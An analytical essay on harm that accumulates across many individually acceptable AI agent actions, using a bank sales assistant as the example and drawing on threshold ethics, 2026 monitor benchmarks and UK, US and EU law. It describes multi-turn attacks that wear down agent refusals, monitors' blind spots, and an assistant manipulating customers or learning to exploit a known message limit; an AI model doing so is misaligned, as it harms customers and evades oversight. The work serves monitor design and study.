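Notes by Pomona College (2019) credit Jonathan Glover with separating absolute thresholds, such as the number of votes needed to win an election, from discrimination thresholds, which concern what people can detect. Kagan's argument is most convincing for absolute thresholds, as when a supplier sends orders in batches, but he extends it to the torturers. If their victim is asked repeatedly whether she is in pain, she says "no" at the start and "yes" by the end, so her answer must change at some press. Kagan infers that at least one state must feel different from the one before it. Since nobody knows which press will make the difference, every press carries some expected harm.

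Julia Nefsky rejects this inference in her 2011 reply to Kagan. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, agrees with her and describes how the victim might answer. After press 412, the victim says that she feels the same as before the press and is not in pain. After press 413, she again says that she feels the same as before, but now says that she is in pain. If harm has to be something the victim experiences, press 413 seems to have done none, because she noticed no difference.

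Spiekermann claims only that neighbouring states feel the same. He denies that "feels the same as" is transitive, so his claim implies nothing about states that are far apart. He doesn't rely on the tolerance principle, according to which if she is not in pain after press 412, she is not in pain after press 413, and he accepts that such a principle must fail.

But the view that no message does any harm is hard to combine with any numerical measure of harm. If the customer's harm has a definite amount after each message and rises from 0 to 1.20, the sixty changes can't all be zero. Anyone who holds that view must therefore deny either that her harm has a definite amount at each stage, or that the harm of a message is the change in that amount. Both denials seem hard to accept, at least when someone ends up clearly worse off. Chappell can also explain the victim's answers. Her failure to notice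 a difference shows only that she can't detect one by direct comparison, and her new report of pain suggests that there was one to detect.

Nefsky has further doubts about relying on expected harm. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, she points out that each individual has either a tiny chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny difference. But with a checker that uses a budget, no single step's expected harm has to be large enough to worry about, only the sum across steps.

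### One agent acting many times and many agents acting once

An operator whose agent does all the harm may not need to settle this argument. Spiekermann notes that a short drive may cause no perceptible harm, but we can still criticise the driver for a whole year of driving. A trajectory-level check similarly treats the sixty messages as one assistant's campaign, which clearly harmed the customer.

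The self-torturer acts repeatedly too, but she also suffers the result, so she has a reason to stop in time. Spiekermann notes that this kind of reason doesn't easily apply to the torturers, who are hurting somebody else. The savings assistant resembles both cases, because one agent acts many times and another person is harmed. The customer can't choose when the assistant stops, and an assistant trained to sell has little reason to choose a stopping point, so the operator has to set one.

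The hardest case for a verifier is when sixty assistants from sixty companies each send her one message. No assistant's trajectory contains a campaign, so it again helps to consider sets of acts, as Parfit does. Spiekermann proposes looking at the smallest groups of acts that together make a perceptible difference. If a torture victim can feel any two button presses together but never one alone, each press belongs to pairs that she can feel. A torturer should then refrain from pressing as long as the other press in at least one of those pairs might or might not happen.

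On this view, if 999 torturers have already pressed their buttons, the last one may press too, since the rest of the harm is fixed. Spiekermann accepts this, but Parfit was inclined not to. As a rule for AI agents, it would be easy to abuse. An assistant that finds 59 messages already in a customer's inbox could justify sending another because she wouldn't notice one more, whereas a shared budget would prevent it from sending the message.

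Kagan objects to dividing the total harm equally among the agents involved, because an agent's share of a result doesn't show how much difference the agent made. Parfit had a similar objection, which Chappell illustrates with a rescue. Suppose five rescuers will save 100 people without any help. If a sixth joins them, her equal share would be almost 17 people, but she could save ten more people by working elsewhere. Similarly, if the bank replaces one sales message with a phone call, it should subtract what that message would have added to the pressure, which need not be a sixtieth of the total.

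### Evidence about single steps

For some harms, we can measure the effect of a step without asking how anyone feels. Suppose 5% of customers would move their savings into the unsuitable product without any messages, and 65% do so after sixty messages. The probability rises by 60 percentage points, an average of one point per message. So the messages can't all have zero effect, even if no customer notices a difference.

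Detecting the effect of a single message would be much harder. If the rise is steady, 35% of customers move their money after 30 messages and 36% after 31. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 36,000 customers in each group. To compare 20 messages with 40, they would need only about 85 in each group. A study that finds no effect from a single message is therefore weak evidence that there is none. An operator deciding how much harm to count for each message should compare conversations of very different lengths. No bank should wear customers down as an experiment, so it would have to rely on old records, in which the customers who received more messages may have differed from the rest to begin with.

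Even a very large study of this kind couldn't tell steady harm from sudden harm. If every customer gives in at a single message, but at a different one for each, the average still rises smoothly. Researchers would have to follow individual customers to see whether the pressure they report rises gradually or suddenly. A budget can use the same estimate of average harm in both cases, but if the harm is sudden, step checks could also look for the messages that cause it. For example, if customers tend to give in when a message reaches them just after a bereavement, a checker that has a record of the bereavement can block that message.

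No experiment of this kind would settle the disagreement between Chappell and Nefsky about felt pressure, because both can accept everything the customers report. They disagree about whether an experience can get worse without the person being able to tell. If it can, scoring each message is the right approach, however small the scores. If it can't, the scorer should assess stretches of conversation long enough for the customer to feel a difference. Grading messages in batches of ten, as when single scores round to zero, would work on either view if ten messages are enough for the customer to notice a difference.

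## What tests of agent monitors have found

Testing whether monitors catch harm that builds up requires runs in which every step is acceptable by itself. If one step is plainly bad, a good enough step check can catch it, however late it comes. Most of the 2026 tests use harmful runs with one or a few bad steps, sometimes prepared by earlier ones. They provide a lot of evidence about how well monitors find such steps, but much less about how well monitors catch cases like the sixty mild messages.

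### A harmful request after harmless ones

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, tested agents rather than monitors. They had nine models act as office assistants in a folder where changes carried over from one request to the next. The benchmark has 157 scripted conversations, or chains, mostly of 4 to 20 requests. In a harmful chain, the user typically starts with ordinary edits, perhaps mentions a deadline, and at a chosen turn asks for a change that would weaken a safeguard or falsify a record. The attack succeeds only if the file ends up in an unsafe state that the researchers defined in advance, whatever the agent says about it. Another 22 chains contain only harmless requests.

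Across nine models, attacks succeeded in 44.4% of the 1,403 scored cases. (The paper's policy discussion gives 42.6%, but the counts for the individual models add up to 44.4%.) Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Haiku 4.5, at 20.5%, and most often against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, at 92.9%. Another 20% of cases were too ambiguous to classify. These count as failed attacks, so the true rate could be as high as 64%.

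The paper's comparison of benchmarks lists the harmful request as "localized", meaning concentrated in one place, although the title suggests accumulation. The earlier edits do no damage, and an agent that refused the one bad request would leave the folder in order. The benchmark measures whether an agent still refuses after a stretch of ordinary work. Most of the remedies that Bisconti and colleagues suggest, such as human approval for changes to important files, are step checks.

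It is hard to tell how much the earlier turns matter. Harmful requests succeeded less often in the first turn than in turns 3 to 10, but the requests also differed between chains, so timing may not explain the gap. Sending the same request at turn 1 and at turn 10 would be a better test of timing. GPT-5.3 Codex complied in 72% of the chains labelled "slow boil", against 23.1% overall. But it also complied in some of the "sudden pivot" chains, so an attacker may not need to escalate gradually. Each model was run on each chain only once, so results for small groups of chains are unreliable.

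An agent can also get a low attack success rate by doing very little. When GPT-5.3 Codex ran inside different agent software, attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time, but it changed a file in only 6.4% of the harmless cases, down from 91.9%. The same problem affects monitors, since one that stops every run misses no attacks.

### Finding the step at fault

*HINTBench* tests monitors, or at least models that audit recorded runs. Its 596 runs average 24 steps each. The researchers made the 400 synthetic risky runs by inserting one to three faults into safe ones. In one such fault, the agent books a hotel when the user only wanted to compare hotels.

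The auditor has to say whether a run is risky, which steps are at fault and what kind of fault each one is. The researchers score the answers about steps with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of named steps that really are at fault, with recall $R$, the share of faulty steps that the auditor names:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A step named by the auditor counts as correct if it is within three steps of a labelled fault. *Strict-F1* also requires the auditor to name the right type of fault, out of twelve in the harder version. Suppose the faults are at steps 8 and 15, and an auditor names steps 10, 15 and 20 but gets the type right only for step 15. If we ignore the types, two of its three answers are correct and it has found both faults, so its F1 is 0.8. Under the strict rule, only one answer is correct, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and Strict-F1 is 0.4.

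On a scale from 0 to 100, the best Strict-F1 for any model was 37.9, while trained people averaged 73.2. When the score ignored the type of fault, models reached about 61 and people 90. This is a poor result for the models because the rule accepts any guess within three steps of a fault. In a run of 24 steps, a single random guess has roughly a 29% chance of landing that close to any given fault.

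The researchers inserted the faults themselves and people could find most of them, so these scores can't be explained by harm that is spread over the whole run with no single step to find. The measure would not work for harm of that kind. If annotators labelled none of the sixty sales messages, an auditor would have nothing to find, and if they labelled all sixty, it could get a perfect score by naming every message. In either case, an auditor would get no credit for correctly answering that the harm was in the conversation as a whole and not in any single message.

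Detecting that something went wrong is easier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3 on this task, against 91.0 for people. The researchers also cut each risky run off just after its first risky action and asked the models to judge this prefix. We can work out detection and false-alarm rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from its published scores:

| What the model read | Risky cases caught | Safe cases flagged |
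|---|---|---|
| Finished runs | 87.5% | 24% |
| Prefixes | 40% | 6.5% |

This comparison is fairer than most because both rows use the same model, labels and source of runs. When it saw only the prefix, the model raised fewer alarms, both correct and false. Some loss was to be expected, since a finished run may contain two more faults and their consequences. Still, the prefix ends with the risky action, and the model missed it more than half the time. An operator who picks a monitor for its results on finished runs may find that it performs worse live.

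*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) labels only whole runs. It contains 1,000 runs averaging nine turns, and about half are unsafe. Some have a delayed trigger, where an early step that looks harmless becomes dangerous when a later step uses it. This is closer to harm by combination than anything in HINTBench, but it still differs from harm by addition.

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 for detection, at 76.7%. It caught 87% of the unsafe runs but, judging by its published precision, also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Gemini 3 Flash caught 71% of the unsafe runs and flagged about 18% of the safe ones, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher. Which model is better depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes.

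The models were much worse at explaining what had gone wrong. GPT-5.4 identified the source of the risk in 33.6% of the unsafe runs and the way the agent failed in 13.5%. The second figure is low partly because the failure categories are unclear, since people agreed with one another only 67.3% of the time. Even so, operators will have trouble fixing an agent if the monitor can't identify how it failed.

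### Estimating risk as the run goes on

*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates, after each step, how likely the run is to turn out unsafe. A second language model reads the run. The monitor uses that model's internal activations instead of its written answers, and a small network tracks how the activations change from step to step.

Nobody had to label single steps to train it. For safe runs, the training pushes the estimate down at every prefix. For unsafe runs, it pushes the estimate up, gently at first and harder later on. It also compares an early score $\ell_e$ with a later score $\ell_l$ from the same unsafe run and adds the penalty

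$$\max(0,\; m - \ell_l + \ell_e),$$

which is zero only if the later score is higher by at least the margin $m$.

TRACES suits harm that accumulates, because the monitor never has to identify which step was to blame. But a rising score isn't evidence that harm accumulated, since training pushes the score to rise even when the only bad step comes first. The score estimates where the run is heading and can fall again, so TRACES isn't a form of monotone accounting.

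The most useful result for the dispute between step checks and trajectory checks is a comparison with a simpler version, which scores the steps independently and goes by the most suspicious ones. Both versions used the same ATBench data. The third column follows from the published accuracy and recall if the test set had 99 unsafe and 101 safe runs, which fits the reported percentages:

| Version | Unsafe runs caught by the end | Safe runs flagged by the end | Unsafe runs caught before the end | Early alarms that were correct |
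|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps scored independently | 61.6% | 7.9% | 23.2% | 95.8% |
| Full TRACES | 91.9% | 20.8% | 41.4% | 75.9% |

On the same assumption, the step version raised 24 early alarms, one of them false, and the full version raised 54, 13 of them false. The full version therefore gave 18 more useful warnings and 12 more false ones, a trade-off many operators would accept.

However, some of the difference may come from the two versions' alarm thresholds. On a threshold-independent measure of how well the scores separate unsafe from safe runs before they end, the step version got 76.1 and the full version 77.9. A more sensitive threshold might have given the step version many of the same early warnings. The full version's advantage on finished runs seems more reliable, with an accuracy of 85.5% against the step version's 77.0%.

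Another version shows that early alarms are easy to get if false ones aren't counted. It was trained to treat unsafe runs as unsafe from the first step. It caught 86.9% of unsafe runs before they ended, but only 56.6% of its early alarms were correct.

### Stopping at the right time

A monitor can raise an alarm too late to prevent harm, even if the run hasn't ended, or too early, before there is any sign of danger. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures both errors in 1,139 dangerous runs. In each run, it marks the first turn with an observable warning sign and the trigger turn, after which harm would be irreversible. For example, the first sign might be a warning that some files are critical, and the trigger might be the agent's command to delete them. A monitor reads the run turn by turn and should stop it at or after the first sign but before the trigger.

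On average, the 16 models stopped 46.6% of the runs too early and only 0.4% too late. The best model, GPT-4o, made a "perfect" stop in 40.7% of runs, which also requires naming the exact type of risk. It was neither early nor late in 68.2% of runs. GPT-4o had also produced the first set of labels, which may have helped it, although Gemini 2.5 Pro and human reviewers checked them. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself did badly. Most of the 16 models are old, so the pattern of errors is probably more informative than the ranking.

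The scoring seems to count a stop as late if the monitor waits until the agent proposes the deletion and then blocks it, even though no file is lost. This is harsh on step checks, because waiting until then may be the best policy for an action that a monitor can block before it runs.

To see what caused the early stops, Sun and colleagues replaced alarming words such as "knife" and "transfer" with neutral ones and left the events unchanged. Before the change, Gemini 2.5 Pro and QwQ-32B had each stopped more than 60% of the runs too early. Afterward, Gemini correctly timed its stop in 115 of the runs it had stopped early, compared with only 27 for QwQ-32B. The researchers conclude that the open models they tested depend more on single words. These counts include only improvements, so we can't tell how many runs got worse. Monitors that react to alarming words would struggle with the savings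 conversation, which contains none. They might also stop the bank's assistant the first time it mentions a transfer.

Each run in PASTABench leads up to one trigger turn. In the savings case, the transfer could be the trigger, but most of the pressure comes before it. A monitor that stopped the assistant at message 59 would count as on time.

### Monitors trained on single steps

StepGuard, a model that Zheng and colleagues trained to check tool actions, also checks prefixes, meaning everything the agent has done so far. Its training data include pairs of runs that are identical up to a certain step, where one takes an unsafe action and the other a safe one. Since the history is the same in both, the model can't learn to flag a run just because it contains a suspicious email or a powerful tool.

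In two benchmarks where attackers try to hijack an agent, StepGuard cut the average success rate of attacks by 77.3%, while the agent's performance on its real tasks fell by 2.8 points. This is strong evidence that checking each action can be worth the loss in performance. The result doesn't show whether StepGuard catches harm that builds up gradually, because the researchers discarded every planned run that did not have a unique unsafe step. StepSafe's instructions have a similar limitation, because auditors must identify the earliest action that becomes unsafe.

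Zheng and colleagues also tested other monitors on both kinds of data. ToolSafe's checking model, trained on single steps, correctly judged 91.7% of the actions in one step-level benchmark but only 56.6% of the whole runs in ATBench, where random guessing would get about 50%. AgentDoG, trained on whole runs, got 61.9% on ATBench but only 53.7% on the step-level benchmark. It seems hard to predict a monitor's accuracy on one task from its accuracy on the other, so an operator who wants both kinds of check should test each separately.

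Comparisons across papers are much less reliable, even when the benchmark has the same name. On ATBench, GPT-5.4's accuracy is 73.7% in the benchmark's own paper and 65.9% in the StepGuard paper, while GPT-5.2's is 69.0% in the benchmark's paper and 51.5% in the TRACES paper. Different prompts or different selections of runs could explain this. Warning times are even harder to compare because TRACES counts any alarm before the run ends, PASTABench counts alarms between two marked turns, and StepShield measures from the first rogue step. Two other tests don't provide a reliable comparison either. The SafetyDrift comparison gave its own monitor an advantage, and OpenAI's replay of misbehaving agents reported no rates.

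### Long conversations

OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones. The first-turn results in *Boiling the Frog* are weak evidence of the same problem in agents. Monitors may have this problem too. As runs got longer, the language-model judge in StepShield caught fewer violations in time.

But a safeguard that weakens is a different problem from harm that adds up. If a model gives dangerous advice in message 80 that it would have refused to give in message 2, that message is itself a bad step, and a separate checker that reads only that message can catch it. This checker may do better than a judge of the whole conversation, because it hasn't read the 79 messages that changed the model's behaviour. Operators therefore have reason to use both step checks and broader checks in long conversations.

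None of the benchmarks described here scores the same conversations both message by message and as a whole for manipulation or for a user's growing dependence on an assistant. Researchers would need both scores to find out whether mild messages add up to harm. ATBench includes psychological harm as a category, but none of the four models with results for each category named this harm correctly in more than 16% of the runs where it was the main harm. The benchmark for HRGuard comes closer, but its users ask for help manipulating somebody else, and five turns leave little room for pressure to build slowly.

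Pairing the scores of single messages with a rating of the whole conversation would be informative even without a monitor. If the rating mostly follows the worst message, checking each step is the right approach. If it follows the sum of the message scores, a cumulative budget is roughly right. If two conversations with the same sum get very different ratings, perhaps because one conversation's messages were spread over five years, adding up scores isn't enough and somebody has to judge the whole conversation.

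### An experiment that would separate the four views

The missing experiment needs runs in which human reviewers approve every step seen on its own, but other people judge the whole run harmful. StepGuard's pairs share the same history and differ in the next step, whereas this experiment would keep the kind of step the same and vary the number of steps, their order and their recipients.

The researchers would start with the steps. Reviewers would read each message with only the customer's last reply, without knowing which conversation it came from. Requiring every reviewer to pass every message sounds rigorous but would work badly. If each of three reviewers mistakenly objects to 2% of harmless messages, the chance that a harmless sixty-message conversation survives is $0.98^{180}$, or less than 3%. Short conversations would survive far more often, which would ruin a study of length. With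 five reviewers and a rule that allows one objection per message, about 79% of harmless sixty-message conversations would survive. If a reviewer misses a truly bad message one time in five, such a message would get through less than 1% of the time. (Both figures assume that reviewers err independently, which is optimistic.)

A second group, who haven't seen the step verdicts, would judge the conversations after 5, 10, 20, 40 or 60 messages. Each person would see a given conversation at only one length, so that approving a shorter version couldn't influence their judgment of a longer one. The researchers would then know what share of reviewers object at each length, without having to identify exactly where manipulation begins. If half of them object after 30 messages, a monitor that stops the assistant at message 22 has acted eight messages earlier.

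The runs should also include cases where the four approaches disagree. A budget without credits already behaves like monotone accounting, so the budget in this test would have to give credit for corrective messages. If each monitor works as intended, the results should look something like this:

| Type of run | Step check | Judge of each prefix | Budget with credit | Total that can only rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
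| Sixty mild sales messages to one customer | Passes | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| The same, with corrective messages in between | Passes | Depends on the overall effect | Stops late or not at all | Stops |
| Confidential file read, then an email with its contents | Passes | Stops | Passes | Passes |
| One false claim among mild messages | Stops | Stops | May pass | May pass |
| Sixty helpful messages about a mortgage | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

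The third row assumes that each step is scored without regard to earlier ones and that the email's contents look harmless to someone who doesn't know where they came from. Reviewers' judgments of the conversations with corrective messages would show which of the last two columns is right. If reviewers find those conversations acceptable, a total that can only rise is causing false alarms. If they still find them harmful, giving credit for the corrective messages was a mistake. The mortgage conversations test whether monitors and reviewers object to any long conversation.

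All four monitors should use the same underlying model, and the researchers should set each monitor's threshold so that it stops the same share of harmless runs, say 5%. They would have to calculate that share from whole runs rather than single verdicts, and test the monitors on different runs from those used to choose the thresholds.

The researchers would need about 150 harmful runs for each monitor to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that catches 60% of harmful runs from one that catches 75%. They would need fewer if all four monitors were tested on the same runs. If five people read every message in 150 runs of sixty messages, that makes 45,000 readings. This is a lot of work, but the messages are short, and some could appear in more than one conversation.

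The experiment would have to use actors or simulated customers, because nobody should wear down real people for a test. It would therefore compare the monitors with reviewers' judgments of a conversation, not with the harm a customer would have suffered. A reviewer reads sixty messages in a few minutes, while a customer receives them over months, so reviewers might overestimate or underestimate the pressure. Researchers could check this by asking people who have been through long sales campaigns to review some of the same conversations.

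## How law draws a line through conduct that builds up

An operator who allows 25 sales messages will have to explain why the limit isn't 24 or 26. Legislators and courts have long faced this problem, since they often deal with acts that are each lawful but add up to harm.

### Endicott's defendants

The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, as Asgeirsson reports, imagines a series of identical defendants whom the state must prosecute "within a reasonable time", each coming to trial one day later than the last. A single day doesn't seem to make a reasonable delay unreasonable. But to avoid trials that come far too late, the courts must try one defendant and dismiss the charges against another who waited one day longer. Similar cases are then treated differently, officials gain discretion, and defendants can't predict the outcome. Endicott thinks all three conflict with the traditional idea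 of the rule of law.

Asgeirsson points out that this argument relies on a tolerance principle, which most theorists of vagueness reject. He thinks the argument would work almost as well if it relied on borderline cases instead. Even if there is an exact last reasonable day, judges don't know which day it is, so they couldn't use it to justify treating the two defendants differently.

Endicott argues that exact rules, such as a 180-day deadline for trial, can be arbitrary too when they don't reflect the reasons for having a rule. Suppose the purpose is to hold trials while witnesses still remember what happened. A case that depends on one person's memory may be too old to try fairly after 100 days, while a fraud case that depends on bank records may still be fair to try after 250. The deadline would allow the first trial and bar the second. A judge with a vague rule can treat the two cases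 differently for a good reason, and Endicott thinks this sometimes outweighs the disadvantages of vagueness.

A bank faces the same choice. It can forbid its assistant from running "manipulative campaigns" or allow it to send at most 25 messages. Two reviewers applying the vague rule may stop the same conversation at different points. The message limit is exact, but it cuts off a customer who asked for weekly reminders and still allows 25 messages to a woman whose husband has just died.

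### Harassment

The UK's *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* prohibits a person in England and Wales from pursuing a course of conduct that amounts to harassment of someone else, if he knows or ought to know that it does. He ought to know if a reasonable person with the same information would think so. Harassment includes causing alarm or distress. A course of conduct against one person requires conduct on at least two occasions, and speech counts. No single act has to be unlawful, but the court has to find that the course of conduct amounts to harassment.

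Under this test, the bank could not easily defend itself by saying that its checker read only one message at a time. The bank has records of all sixty, so a reasonable person with the bank's information would know about the whole campaign. Companies can be defendants in criminal cases under the Act, according to *Protection from harassment or stalking* (Card and Molloy, 2016), which cites a case against the Bank of Scotland. A court would still have to decide whether sixty polite messages amount to harassment.

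The minimum of two occasions excludes single acts but leaves the court to judge whether repeated conduct is harassment. Two friendly reminders, for example, meet the minimum and are plainly not harassment.

Parliament has also changed how many occasions the law requires. The original 1997 version required at least two in every case. An amendment that took effect in 2005 added a ban on harassing two or more people to make somebody do something they don't have to do, or stop doing something they are entitled to do. For this ban, one occasion for each victim is enough. Sixty messages to sixty different customers would meet that requirement, although one polite reminder each would hardly be harassment. Parliament presumably wanted to cover a different kind of campaign, not to correct a mistake about when harassment begins.

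Splitting the work between people doesn't necessarily avoid the law either. If one person helps or persuades another to act, the act counts as the conduct of both. Three people who arrange to take turns writing to the same victim can be responsible for one course of conduct, much as a shared budget adds up the messages from three assistants. But this rule wouldn't combine the messages of sixty companies that each wrote to her once without knowing about one another.

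### Coercive control

Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* covers controlling or coercive behaviour between current or former partners, or between relatives. It applies only if the offender behaves this way "repeatedly or continuously", the behaviour has a serious effect on the victim, and the offender knows or ought to know that it will.

The section sets no minimum number of acts and no time limit. According to a practice note, *Controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship*, there must be evidence of a pattern, and a single incident or incidents several years apart are not enough. The note's examples include daily control over someone's clothes, food or money. Asking a partner every day for a year what she spent may therefore be part of the crime, even though asking once is lawful.

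A serious effect can mean either that the victim feared violence on at least two occasions or that serious alarm or distress substantially disrupted the victim's usual daily life. The only number in this definition counts the times the victim felt fear rather than the offender's acts. A bank can't commit this offence against a customer, but its monitor could similarly look for effects on her, such as whether she has stopped answering calls about her existing account. That would avoid adding up pressure scores, although some effects might appear only after most of the harm.

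### Hostile workplaces

Abner Morgan, a Black employee of the American railway company Amtrak, complained of racial jokes, racial epithets and unfair discipline over several years. US law gave him 300 days to file a charge with the federal agency for employment discrimination, and many of the incidents were older than that when he filed. In *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether those older incidents could still count.

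The Court treated two kinds of claim differently. A dismissal or a refusal to promote happens on a definite day, and the time limit for a claim runs from that day. A hostile work environment "cannot be said to occur on any particular day", because it results from the combined effect of many acts, each of which may be lawful on its own. The employee must show that the conduct was severe or pervasive enough to create an abusive working environment. A court considers how frequent and serious the conduct was, whether it was threatening or humiliating, and how far it interfered with the employee's work.

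A claim meets the filing deadline if at least one act that contributes to the hostile environment falls within the filing period. The court can then consider all the other acts, however old they are. In one of the Court's examples, hostile acts occur on days 1 to 100 and then not again until day 401. If the last act belongs to the same pattern, the court can consider all the earlier ones. This is very different from a harm total that fades over time. However, the pattern may end if the employer steps in, which is closer to a manager's reset.

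The Court also rejected a test that would have excluded older acts if the employee could reasonably have sued over them at the time. That test would have required judges to decide when the conduct first became recognisable as unlawful, whereas the Court's own rule does not require them to find the first day the workplace was hostile.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act applies to the savings assistant more directly. Article 5(1)(a) bans putting an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it if it deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour, or aim to. The distortion must lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited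 practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks it risks a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Harm that builds up is mentioned in *Recital 29*, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, but not in the article itself. The recital describes significant harms "including harms that may be accumulated over time". The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* add that psychological harms may accumulate without being immediately apparent, and that "the cumulative effects of multiple actions" matter when assessing severity. They treat brief, reversible effects as less significant unless they happen often. But they give no figure for significant harm, which authorities must assess case by case. The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret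 the Act authoritatively, as the Commission explained in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

These passages clearly allow the *harm* to accumulate. It is less clear that a manipulative *technique* can consist of many innocent messages. The savings assistant never lies to the customer or hides anything from her, so no single message obviously uses a banned technique. The Commission mentions combinations of techniques with a "compound impact", but it is discussing techniques that are already manipulative, deceptive or subliminal.

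One could reply that the campaign itself is the technique. The Commission's definition includes techniques that objectively aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, and the recital covers people who notice the influence but can't resist it, which describes the tired customer well. But the recital excludes ordinary lawful advertising, and the Commission wants the bans read narrowly because the fines are so high. The wider reading seems to fit the ban's purpose better, especially after a customer has refused, but a bank couldn't be sure that a court would adopt it.

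Article 5(1)(b) may apply more easily, because it requires no manipulative technique. It bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. If the assistant learned to write more often to older customers because they gave in sooner, the bank might break this rule even if every message was polite.

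The bank also couldn't escape the ban on manipulation just because nobody meant the assistant to manipulate. The Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training. It does allow for incidental behaviour if the company took suitable precautions against reasonably likely harms. A record of checks on whole conversations would presumably be better evidence of such precautions than a record of sixty messages that each passed a check on their own.

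### Judgments, counts and limits

| Rule | What the single acts must be | What the whole must be | Number in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment of one person | Conduct on at least two occasions | Harassment | Two occasions |
| Coercive control | Repeated or continuous behaviour | Controlling or coercive, with a serious effect | Two fears of violence, as one way to show the effect |
| Hostile work environment | At least one contributing act within the filing period | Severe or pervasive enough to be abusive | 180 or 300 days |
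| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Use of a banned technique | Distorted decisions and significant harm | None |

All four rules require someone to judge the conduct as a whole. The law on harassment and one of the two ways to prove coercive control also require a minimum number of occasions, but reaching that number is never enough to prove the offence. The filing period is a true numerical limit, but it limits how long an employee can wait to file rather than the amount of abuse.

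None of these rules works like a cumulative budget, under which exceeding a number is itself the violation. Legislators do set numeric limits on quantities they can measure, such as a driver's speed. This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that a budget suits spending better than pressure, because no legislature has had software that could score every message in a campaign. But if nobody trusts the scores, the bank is in much the same position as the legislators.

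### What a monitor can borrow from a court

A judge can decide that sixty messages together amounted to harassment without saying which one crossed the line. The judge has heard both sides, gives reasons, and can consider everything that happened. A monitor checking an AI agent's messages has to allow or block the 26th with only the first 26 to go on.

Courts can also act before a course of harassment is complete. Under the *Protection from Harassment Act*, a person can bring a civil claim over harassment that she expects, and the court can grant an injunction against it. Breaking the injunction without a reasonable excuse is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. The court judges the pattern once and then sets an exact rule for that defendant, so if the injunction forbids all contact, one friendly message is enough to break it.

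A verifier could do the same. Suppose a judge reads the whole conversation after message 20 and finds that the customer has repeatedly said no. The judge could then forbid the assistant from mentioning the product to her again, and a step check could enforce the ban. The step check would only have to recognise the product's name or a description of it, not decide whether message 21 was manipulative.

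The verifier could also allow for excuses, as the harassment law does. Under that law, a defendant has a defence if he shows that his conduct was reasonable in the circumstances. The rule that allows two approaches after a refusal could let the assistant make more if it gives a reason that the verifier can check, such as a real improvement in the product's terms. This would avoid some of the mistakes of a fixed count. A vague reason, such as "the customer may have changed her mind", shouldn't be enough, because the assistant could give it every time.

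The "reasonable person" test is harder to borrow. A language model can predict what most people would think of a conversation, but the bank chose the model and its instructions, and may benefit if the model is lenient. An appeal to someone outside the bank would reduce this problem without slowing the first decision.

### The case for an arbitrary but public line

If any limit between 10 and 40 messages is defensible, the bank needs to show only that having a limit is better than having none and that 25 is within that range. It doesn't need to show that 25 is better than 24. A limit of 200 would be outside the range.

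A limit that everyone knows in advance also has advantages whatever the exact number is. Customers can tell when the bank has broken it, auditors can check thousands of conversations against it, and the bank can't change it after seeing how much a particular customer might invest. In *Morgan*, the Supreme Court defended strict filing deadlines on similar grounds, repeating an earlier judgment that keeping to them is the best guarantee of even-handed treatment.

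US courts can also strike down laws that are too vague to give ordinary people fair notice or that encourage arbitrary arrests. McCarl criticises this doctrine in *Incoherent and Indefensible*, but both concerns also apply to agents. A company that builds a sales assistant needs to know what will count as a violation, and its customers need to know that the reviewer isn't making up a new standard for each case.

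The reasons for a limit can also narrow the range. Suppose no reviewers object to a conversation after 10 messages, all of them object after 40, and the share who object rises steadily in between. Write $p$ for that share, and suppose that wrongly allowing the next message is $r$ times as bad as wrongly stopping the assistant. If we treat $p$ as the probability that the conversation has become unacceptable, the assistant should stop when

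$$p\,r > 1-p, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

With $r=4$, the assistant should stop once more than 20% of reviewers object, which happens just after message 16. With $r=3$ it could continue until message 17, and with $r=5$ only until message 15. Nobody knows $r$ precisely enough to choose between these limits, but all of them are well below 25. (Treating disagreement as a probability is also questionable if borderline cases have no correct answer.) The operator therefore has good reasons to choose a limit near 16, and only the choice of exactly 16 is arbitrary.

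Who sets the limit also matters. In the harassment law, Parliament set the count and courts judge the conduct, so the accused does neither. A bank that sets its own limit has a reason to set it high, and could excuse doing so by calling every number in the range arbitrary. A regulator would be a better choice. Failing that, the bank could let people outside the sales department set the limit, and publish their reasons.

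### The case against

If the limit is known, the assistant can learn exactly how much pressure it can get away with. An assistant trained on sales would probably learn to send 16 messages to every reluctant customer, including many it would otherwise have left alone after three. The company also has an incentive to change what it counts, for instance by putting three reminders into one long message. Under a vague standard, a cautious company stops earlier because it can't be sure where the violation begins.

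Endicott's objection remains as well. The bank cares about whether it is wearing the customer down, and the number of messages measures that only roughly. As the checker relies more on the number, people may pay less attention to the customer. A staff member who sees that the customer has had 12 of her 16 messages might ignore her obvious distress because the conversation is still within the limit.

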